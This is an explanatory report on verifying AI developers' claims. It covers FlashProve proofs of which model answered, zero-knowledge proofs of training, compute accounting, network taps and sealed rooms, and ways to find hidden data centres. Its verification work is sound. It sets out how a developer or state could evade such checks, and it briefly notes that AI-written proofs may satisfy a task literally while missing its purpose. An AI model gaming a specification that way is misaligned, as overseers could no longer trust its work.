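If a developer secretly used another model for 0.3% of its replies, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so proving every reply would be too expensive for most services. Proving one in every 1,000 would raise a service's GPU time by only 7% to 9.5%.

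Sampling and delayed proofs are good for holding a developer to account, but they don't protect a customer in time. If an attacker has added malicious code to a reply, the customer may run it before the proof arrives. In a batch of 24, the proof takes nearly four minutes to arrive, even without a queue.

### Who checks the checker

A customer who runs FlashProve's verifier has to trust that program, since a mistake in it could let a false proof pass. Anthropic wrote it, and Anthropic is one of the developers outsiders might want to check. Yang reports that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, including much of the code and the papers. The description of the protocol alone is 114 pages long.

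Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that Anthropic acknowledges Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore had the main security guarantees proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Human experts set out six top-level statements covering completeness, soundness and zero knowledge, and Claude filled in the reasoning between them. Lean files make up about 95% of the repository.

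FlashProve comes with a C++ verifier for everyday use and a much slower one written in Lean. The team proved that the Lean verifier accepts only claims covered by the soundness theorem. The two verifiers gave the same answer on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version is correct, although tests can't cover every proof a dishonest developer might submit.

According to Pogorelec, Anthropic admits a remaining weakness, which is that the team doesn't promise that the system's paper, formal protocol in Lean and running code all match. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that those definitions describe the program on the customer's computer. A person has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the program, and Anthropic supplies an interactive tool to help.

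Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice about mathematics. It says a Lean proof is valuable but recommends further tests when an AI system has written the code, partly because AI systems sometimes do what a task literally says but miss its purpose. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes applying Claude and Lean to a different proof system, VEIL. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, found strong evidence that VEIL's theorems follow from their assumptions, but calls the exercise "not a suitable substitute" for thorough peer review.

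Anthropic has not formally verified the prover, the program that creates the proofs. Customers can accept this because a sound verifier rejects false proofs no matter what software made them. The risk is mainly to the developer, since a buggy prover might fail to prove a reply the model really gave, or might leak information about the weights.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof covers the exact version of the model that the developer committed to. FlashProve's tests used weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits and the team had then converted to whole-number arithmetic. If a company serves customers a floating-point version but proves replies with a whole-number one, the two may occasionally choose different tokens, leaving the company unable to prove some of its honest replies. If it serves the whole-number version instead, an evaluator needs to have tested that version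 too, since compression can change a model's scores.

A proof depends on the model's input as well as its weights. Commercial services often add hidden instructions to a customer's message. A developer that did so usually couldn't prove the reply from the message alone, because the model would have written something else without the instructions. The developer would have to include them in the input. If it kept them secret from the customer, the proof could show that the committed model produced the reply, but not what the instructions were. The 1,024-token limit is also a serious obstacle, because the instructions, prompt and reply must fit within roughly 750 English words.

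A commitment identifies a set of weights without showing where they came from. If a developer commits to a cheap model and sells it under the name of an expensive one, every proof will still pass. Customers therefore need someone they trust to tell them which commitment belongs to the model that evaluators examined. Anthropic lists this among the uses of FlashProve. If METR had received proofs with its test replies in June, customers could have compared the commitment in those proofs with the one in the proofs for their own replies. A match would show that METR tested the same weights that produced the customers' replies, but not that the model is safe.

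To use FlashProve, developers of closed models would also have to disclose their models' architecture. FlashProve hides the weights, the intermediate values and the choice of experts, but OpenAI, for example, would have to reveal how many layers GPT-5.6 Sol has and how large they are. A developer may regard those details as trade secrets.

Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use the proofs to check that a company's chips are serving approved models instead of training stronger ones. The proofs would show that the declared work took place, but as Sun notes, they can't rule out that the company was also training another model.

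Another suggestion is for a developer to prove that it looked for something and failed to find it. For example, before releasing a software patch, it could prove that a given model had used at least a million tokens searching for flaws. At 110 tokens a second, the proof would take about two and a half GPU-hours. It would be good evidence that the search happened, provided the prompts are public, since a developer that wanted to find nothing could ask the model to look in the wrong place.

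### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Researchers have made checks faster by accepting a lower standard of soundness. Anchuri and colleagues first tried spot-checking individual values anywhere in the model. This worked badly because a substituted model's values tended to differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. Their spot checks now follow a random path from the reply back to the prompt. This path always includes the later layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the developer can't change.

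In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the path check caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. It also withstood the natural forgery methods that the researchers tried, but a developer may think of one they didn't try. FlashProve's soundness theorem, by contrast, covers every strategy available to a developer with realistic computing power.

Pal and colleagues start from services that already hide customers' prompts from the server by splitting the calculation between several parties. Their protocols use that privacy to check the result. For one pass of Llama-2-7B, the faster of the approaches they compared with zero-knowledge proofs took about a fifteenth of the time. The comparison dates from February 2026, before FlashProve. The protocols held up against many kinds of cheating, but Pal and colleagues acknowledge that they don't match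 the guarantees of a zero-knowledge proof. The speed is most attractive to a service that would hide prompts anyway, since hiding them in this way is far slower than ordinary inference.

Spot checks on a large number of replies might deter a company, but a rival state has more reason to insist on a full proof, because it may suspect the developer of preparing a type of forgery that no published experiment has tested. For now, the state could get a full proof only for short texts, and only if the developer agreed to produce it.

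## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

FlashProve and similar systems start from a finished set of weights, so their proofs don't show how the developer produced those weights. The same cryptographic tools can support claims about training, but training takes far more computation than generating a reply.

Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts w × x. Suppose w is 3, and a training example gives 10 as the right answer for x = 2. One training step has three parts:

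1. **Forward pass.** The model predicts 3 × 2 = 6, which is 4 too low.
2. **Backward pass.** The software calculates the gradient, −4 × 2 = −8, which shows how to correct the weight.
3. **Update.** With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 3 − 0.1 × (−8) = 3.8.

A proof about a reply covers only the forward pass, but a proof about training has to cover all three parts and show that the next step began with 3.8. In a large model, each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two more in the backward pass, and the optimiser adds more arithmetic. Developers repeat the sequence tens of thousands or even millions of times, and each step depends on the one before.

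Training also uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the data, and the proof must show that these were fixed in advance. Large runs split the work across thousands of GPUs, and the proof must show that the results were combined correctly.

Memory is another obstacle. In their review of proof systems, Xia and colleagues report the memory needed for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

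### Proving every step

The most thorough kind of proof shows that the developer ran a stated procedure on committed data and obtained the committed weights. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning, covering networks with tens of millions of parameters. Training has to go through layers and steps in order, but zkDL can combine their proofs without following that order.

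*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that updates one proof as training proceeds. At each step the developer proves that the step is correct and that the previous proof was valid, so the latest proof covers the whole run so far. The proof stays under two megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run is.

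Making the proof is slow. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, an early version of Kaizen needed 22 minutes per training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports about 15 minutes for the published version. At that speed, proving 80,957 steps, the number used to train Open-1B, would take 2.3 years, and Open-1B has about 160 times as many parameters as the classifier.

VeriLoRA, published in 2026, reached models with 13 billion parameters by covering only LoRA fine-tuning. It reports that proving one step at that size takes about 250 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, so a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days. When Xia and colleagues ran the software, proving a step at 13 billion parameters took 45 seconds with 64 tokens of training text and 327 seconds with 2,048. They also found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, proving a step took 5,000 to 11,100 times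 as long as performing it, compared with the roughly thousandfold slowdown that VeriLoRA reports.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step on two to four GPUs, and its method can combine the proofs into one certificate for the run. Xia and colleagues found no model size stated in the paper, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

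Like replays of fine-tuning, these proofs don't cover the base model's training. Proofs of training also tend to expose trade secrets. Balan and colleagues point out that such proofs hide the data and weights but usually reveal the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which procedure the proof is about.

### Proving a property or a score

A verifier may care about only one property of the training. For example, a hospital may want to know that a model can't reveal much about any one patient. A common safeguard, differential privacy, limits how far each record can change the weights and then adds random noise. Confidential-DPproof and VeriDP prove that the developer applied those limits and added the promised noise. Confidential-PROFITT, from 2023, proves that a developer built a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, with a procedure designed to treat groups fairly.

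Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues introduced ZkAudit in 2024. The developer first proves that it trained the committed model on the committed data. An auditor can later ask a question about the data or the model, such as whether a listed picture is in the training set, and the developer proves that its answer is correct. The data and weights stay secret.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving that a model is close to the best possible one for its data, instead of proving that each training step was done correctly. Suppose a model's error is (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. At w = 3.01 the gradient is only 0.02, which is enough to show that w is close to the optimum, however many steps training took. The idea suits simple statistical models with a single best answer, but large language models don't have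 one that anybody can identify.

With Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the developer instead proves the model's score on a set of test texts. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next token, and an acceptable range. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The work of proving this doesn't grow with the number of training steps, because the proof covers only a forward pass over the texts.

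Despite its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't prove that any particular training took place. A model could reach the required score on medical texts because its developer trained it on pirated medical textbooks, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate doesn't guarantee provenance. They also suggest measuring how well a model predicts a particular text, as a sign of whether it has memorised that text. The proof would make the measurement trustworthy, but as with other membership tests, a high score could still come from training on reviews and fan pages rather than the text itself.

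These are the reported times for making each proof:

| System | What the developer proves | Model size (parameters) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million | 15 minutes per step |
| ZkAudit | Every training step, then answers to an auditor's questions | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step | 13 billion | About 250 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | Privacy limits and noise | 41,000 | 100 hours for the run |
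| VeriDP | Privacy limits and noise | Up to 11.2 million | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per training example |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is not a ranking. The zkLLMPoT figure is also less solid than the others because Liang and colleagues added up separate timings of the main operations, run on artificial numbers, and did not time a complete proof for a real model.

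### A proposal for the largest training runs

None of these systems could prove the training of a leading model from scratch. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to do it by proving only a sample of the work. Balan and colleagues describe earlier systems that also proved randomly chosen parts of a run. The June proposal adds evidence from outside the developer's control and is designed for models the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. It works like this:

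1. **Commit before training.** The developer writes a specification of one complete training step, including the model's design, the numerical format and the order of the data. It publishes a hash that covers this specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor never sees the specification itself, so the design can stay secret.
2. **Prove an opening step.** The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
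3. **Hash during training.** At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The developer publishes the roots in a chain, so it can't change them later.
4. **Observe the network.** A device that the auditor owns hashes the traffic between the developer's servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
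5. **Prove sampled steps.** Once the records are fixed, the auditor picks steps and values at random. The developer repeats the chosen work on its GPUs and proves that the results match the specification, the published hashes and the network record.

The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computation for the run. The proof of each step then includes a running total and fails if that total exceeds the limit.

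Most earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers first. This proposal would check the GPUs' own floating-point arithmetic, including the rounding, using about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. Freivalds' shortcut for checking matrix multiplication doesn't work here because it compares two ways of reaching the same result, and rounding would make the answers differ even when the developer is honest.

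The auditor instead picks 4,605 entries at random from each matrix, and the proof recomputes only those. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about one in 10²⁰. As with other random checks, an isolated error would probably go undetected. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge having no firm guarantee for changes to fewer than 1% of entries.

### What the overhead estimates count

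Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run:

| Cost | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes improved software |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
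| Proving sampled steps | 0.33% | Estimate |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000-fold. They describe the overhead in their own, newer paper as roughly five orders of magnitude lower.

That comparison is misleading because the estimates cover different work. The 500,000-fold figure is for proving the training computation with existing methods. Most of the 2 to 10% goes to keeping records that would let the developer prove a step if asked, and the proofs add little only because the auditor asks for so few. The suggested plan for a 100,000-step run includes 10 full-step proofs and about 10,600 smaller checks. A full-step proof would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost around $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps this way would cost $1.4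 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

Even those full-step proofs would check only a sample of each matrix. The paper estimates that checking every multiplication would take roughly 100,000 times as many equations. At that rate, a complete proof would take over a million times as much computation as the training. The proposal avoids most of that computation by proving much less, so it doesn't refute the earlier estimate.

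The figure for repeatable results is the only one in the table that comes mainly from measurements, and it may not apply to a large cluster. The slowdown ranged from 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% with 8,192. ReplayAudit, the system for checking fine-tuning runs, slowed a model of similar size by 49.9% at 2,048 tokens. The slowdown depends on the software, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose fast deterministic routines individually instead of switching on a general deterministic mode. Their test left out tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each layer's calculations among several GPUs. When they tested that kind of communication separately, the repeatable settings cut its speed by 64 to 89%, though they expect custom software to recover most of the loss. Open-1B's slowdown was much larger, but its results are also the same on any type of chip.

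Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass in the GPUs' own arithmetic, even for a language model with a million parameters. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the method. Another problem is that a run of this size would probably have 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off a deliberate change as one of them.

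The method doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, for which the developer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove them. Most leading models use both, so even a successful proof of concept would leave out much of how developers train them today.

Work on the method is at an early stage. The Manifund funding request *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, from one of the proposal's authors, lists formalising the protocols and building prototypes as work still to do. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the tentative "plan A" is to examine the evidence on computers with no outside connection, and zero-knowledge proofs are "plan B" in case they mature. Xia and colleagues' November review cites the June proposal under a more cautious title,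 *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

### What "we did not use dataset D" would take

Suppose a novelist wants proof that a developer didn't train its model on her books. The developer would have to prove all of the following:

- The committed training data contain no copy of the books, under an exact rule such as "no shared passage of 40 words".
- Training started from random weights, or from a base model that has a similar proof of its own.
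- Every training step used only the committed data.
- The resulting weights are the ones that answer customers.

A system like ZkAudit could prove the claim about the committed data, and a proof like FlashProve's could link the weights to customers' replies. The claim about every step is much harder, because sampling isn't enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a developer that uses more data than it declared as

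1 − α^(−Q),

where α is the actual amount of data divided by the declared amount, and Q is the number of random checks. If the developer secretly doubled its data, seven checks would have a 99% chance of exposing it. If it added 10%, the auditor would need 49. But a whole novel can fit into a single step of a large run, and as with Open-1B, the auditor would have to check nearly every step to be confident of finding it.

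Even a proof of every training step wouldn't cover what happened to the data before the developer committed to them. The developer could use another model to reword the novels and train only on the reworded versions. No 40-word passage would match, and the proof would correctly show that the committed data contained no copy of the books. The proof can't settle whether the developer "used" the novels, because that depends on what "used" means in the claim.

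Filtering raises the same difficulty. If a developer removed every article critical of one drug company before committing to its data, a proof of training on the remaining articles would still be valid. The June proposal would let a developer prove that a public classifier flags only a small share of the committed data as, for example, dangerous, but that proof would not show what the developer had removed.

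A developer could also commit to the raw collection and prove that it applied a stated filter. The verifier would still need to know where the raw collection came from. Akgul and colleagues tie their fine-tuning proofs to a record of the data's origins, but somebody has to vouch for that record. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe the same limit for programs that fetch information from the web. Cryptography can show that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

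## Detecting work the developer never declared

Logs, replays, attestations and proofs cover only the work that the developer chose to record. A developer can leave a second model, an extra training run or a whole data centre out of the records, and every check on those records will still pass.

Baker and colleagues, who study agreements between rival states, distinguish checking declared work from searching for undeclared work. A verifier needs to know whether declared work happened as described and followed the rules. Undeclared work could take place in a data centre the verifier knows about, whose owner reports only some of its jobs, or in one the verifier has never heard of. Verifiers can put instruments in a known data centre, but they have to find a hidden one first.

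A developer that wants to cheat will pick the method least likely to be caught. Suppose a verifier has a 99% chance of catching a false declaration and a 95% chance of catching a hidden job in a known data centre, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre. The developer would build the hidden data centre, so the whole system would have about a 30% chance of catching it, and better proofs about declared work would not raise that figure.

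Baker and colleagues consider only work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the margin of error of most of their methods and go undetected.

### Six layers of evidence

They propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

| Layer | How it could expose undeclared work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip signs a record of every job it runs | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
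| Network taps | Data moving between machines doesn't fit the declared jobs | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | The chips use more power or time than the declared jobs need | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report it deliberately | Staff may be loyal or know too little |
| Interviews | Staff reveal it by accident or contradict each other | Staff may lie well |
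| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Each layer is meant to check both declared and undeclared work without relying on the others. For hidden data centres, the chip layer would use chips that stop working without regular approval from the verifier. A verifier could also use this to disable a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree first. The taps and sensors can't find a hidden building, so those layers would also track chips from the factory or lock whole servers in a similar way.

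If three layers each had a 70% chance of exposing a violation and failed independently, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 97.3% (1 − 0.3³). Real layers would not be fully independent. Taps and power meters, for example, both depend on guards and inspectors to prevent tampering.

People can also help protect the technical layers by exposing attempts to defeat them. A state that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips might need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them could reveal the attempt. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower and interview programmes could start fairly soon, but they expect it to remain possible to circumvent the technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

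### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means comparing the work that a data centre's chips could have done with the work its owner declared. The total number of arithmetic operations is

chips × peak speed × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve.

Suppose a developer has 20,000 NVIDIA H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and runs them for 90 days. It declares one training run of 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Whether this accounts for all 90 days depends on the utilisation:

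| Utilisation | Operations possible in 90 days | Days needed for the declared run | Operations unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 90 | None |
| 50% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 81 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 55% | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | 74 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

If the verifier assumes 45% utilisation and the developer secretly achieves 50%, the developer has nine spare days for a second run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The hidden run could be more than seven times that limit. The verifier would have to know the utilisation to within about 0.65 percentage points to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations in this data centre.

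That precision looks unachievable. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, hardware and software, and is commonly about 50% in training. When Meta trained Llama 3, the time of day alone changed training speed by 1–2%, which at 50% utilisation is a change of 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

The verifier could guard against undeclared work by assuming a high utilisation, but then an honest developer with lower utilisation would look guilty. If the declared run took all 90 days at 45%, a verifier who assumed 55% would ask the developer to explain 16 of them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since the developers would save money on power.

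Power meters provide a second estimate, but the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the clock speed. Developers also repeat some calculations during training because this can be faster than retrieving stored results. The repeated work uses power without adding to the declared total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computing is possible at a given power reading, and says it is an open question how well such readings work against a dishonest operator.

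A verifier could also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. This might reveal that the developer ran a different kind of job, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Compute accounting therefore can't rule out a hidden run, and is best at limiting the size of one.

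### Network taps and a sealed room

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a working draft in 2026 of a system that examines the data entering and leaving a group of servers. It works like this:

1. **Enclose.** The developer arranges its servers so that data can enter and leave only through monitored optical fibres. For a service that answers customers, one enclosed group might contain a few hundred AI chips.
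2. **Copy.** A passive splitter, made of fused glass fibres, sends a copy of the light to a device called a network tap. The tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it.
3. **Commit.** The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. The developer receives the same signal and recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap isn't sending out anything else.
4. **Store.** The developer keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
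5. **Challenge.** The verifier later picks hashes at random. The developer delivers the matching traffic to a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre, where computers with no outside connection check the hashes, replay the jobs and test whether they followed the rules. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

The developer writes the list of jobs but doesn't control which traffic the tap hashes. If an undeclared model answered users through the monitored fibre, the tap would hash its replies too. When the verifier challenged those hashes, the developer would have to produce the replies or fail the check. If the traffic matches the hashes but the replay gives a different result, the cause could be a fault, so the two sides would investigate.

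A job that sent nothing through the fibre would leave no such trace. Its results would still have to leave the building to be useful, so the design also calls for guards, sensors and controls on the equipment people carry in and out. As an optional test, the verifier could fill a server's memory with random data and then request pieces of it within a time limit. A server also storing a hidden model wouldn't have room for all the data. Filling the working memory of a group of servers might take tens of minutes, during which they couldn't do other work.

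*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap for the same purpose in more detail. The paper excludes undeclared data centres from its scope, and MIRI's system likewise works only where the verifier has installed its equipment.

#### Why the design needs no shared chip

Two rival states would struggle to agree on a processor they both trust, because its maker may be a company in one of them. Inspecting the chip may not resolve their doubts, because some forms of sabotage are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

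Nuclear arms control faced this problem decades ago. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a warhead, while its owner wants to keep the design secret. The CIVET system analysed radiation readings on simple hardware that both sides could examine, and showed the inspectors only whether the object had passed. TRIS did a similar job with hardware built for one operation. According to MIRI, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

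A short verdict suits AI inspections too, but replaying a language model takes far more computing than analysing a radiation reading. MIRI therefore proposes that the sealed room contain at least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs match. They wouldn't match if the verifier's computers output model weights or the developer's approved a forbidden job.

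Each side can also use powerful AI chips that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple computer gives the AI chip a job's inputs but not the answer the developer claimed, so the chip can't just copy that answer. The simple computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. The two sides have to share only optical parts, such as splitters and one-way links, which contain no processors and which either side can take away and examine.

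#### What nobody has tested

The complete system exists only as a design, and several parts of it need research:

- **Cleaning the traffic.** Timing and formatting can carry hidden messages, so a device has to remove them. The most advanced one so far is a reprogrammed network switch. Nobody has built the fixed-hardware version that a treaty would probably need.
- **Explaining all the traffic.** The developer would have to account for remote logins and file transfers as well as prompts and replies. MIRI asks engineers how feasible this is.
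- **Monitoring training.** Chips exchange far more data during training than a service exchanges with its customers. The verifier would need to enclose a whole training cluster or tap much faster connections, and engineers are still investigating whether passive splitters work at those speeds.
- **Testing memory.** Nobody has shown that a timed test over a network can tell whether data is in one server's memory or its neighbour's.
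- **Protecting the sealed room.** Even a disagreement between the computers reveals one bit of information, so a verifier could cause faults on purpose to learn something. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

MIRI aims for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. In the draft, MIRI asks outside experts to find mistakes in the design.

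### Finding a hidden data centre

Tracking chips is easier than searching for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at these companies' sites could register each new AI chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction.

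In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed tracking chips and inspecting them. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the weights in its memory. An inspector would then examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that a declared training run had produced the saved weights. Shavit warned that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features and might be impossible for governments to locate. A developer with enough of these chips could train a model undetected.

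Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that there are now 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, of which it has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has looked only for large data centres, and the ones it has identified hold only 15% of the chips.

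Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that about 20,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years. A million equally powerful chips would be enough for 50 such clusters.

#### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones look much more like other buildings:

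| Size in H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it. They base the 10,000 figure on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

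Parshall is much more optimistic about detecting smaller sites. Developers can divide a training run among many small clusters, and MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unregistered. A cluster of that size uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and it runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a measured sample of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% used power as steadily as an AI cluster would.

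Electricity companies have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that a typical site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the amount customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

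A cluster inside a much larger site is harder to find because the site's normal power use can mask it, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts in person. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding at least one cluster in a hidden network would take about as many visits as the US workplace safety agency already makes, roughly 30,000 a year. The draft treaty suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to confirm that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

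The two papers disagree partly because they assume different kinds of access. Satellite imaging requires no cooperation, but Parshall's method requires detailed data from the national grid and the right to enter buildings. A government could use this method to find a private company's hidden clusters, but it would be much less useful against a government that was hiding the clusters itself and could falsify the data. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

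### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

A person can report something that no machine recorded. An electrician may remember wiring an extra room, and an accountant may notice payments for chips that don't appear on any list. Cryptography can't provide this kind of evidence because it needs data to work on.

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably omit many of the people who build and maintain data centres or supply their equipment.

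A state that was breaking an agreement might monitor its employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all relevant staff regularly visit an office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, employees could read the parts of the developer's declaration that cover their own work and say whether those parts are true. Even an engineer who doesn't know that the developer has broken a rule could notice that a project is missing from the declaration.

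Rewards could encourage people to report undeclared work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. A verifier could discourage false accusations by paying only when other evidence confirms the report. Whistleblowers from an authoritarian state might value an offer of asylum more than money.

Inspectors can also check buildings during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, to make sure the plans don't omit a room. The agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, which suggests that inspectors need somebody to tell them where to look.

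None of these methods has a known error rate. A developer could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and silence from everyone else would prove very little. If AI systems did more of the engineering, even fewer people would know about a project. Harack and colleagues consider evidence from staff too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, but useful alongside other methods because verifiers can start collecting it quickly.

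### How soon this could work

Harack and colleagues, writing in 2025 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, judged that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but thought they could after five years of serious effort. Engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips, such as network taps, in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce new chips and data centres would have to adopt them. They expected verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years.

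The estimate depends on governments wanting such a system enough to pay for it and admit inspectors. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a case where new ways of verifying missiles helped make an agreement possible.

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that the search for hidden data centres will keep up as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, because an agreement would have to cover smaller and smaller sites. Tracking new chips would still work, but chips already in circulation would become more useful to a cheat every year. They also find that existing proposals pay more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones.

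Decentralised training strengthens this objection. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals will still work if this happens. But a verifier would then have to find sites too small to recognise in satellite images, and Parshall's method for finding them requires a rival government to hand over honest data about its power grid.

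## Obtaining the evidence and using it in a dispute

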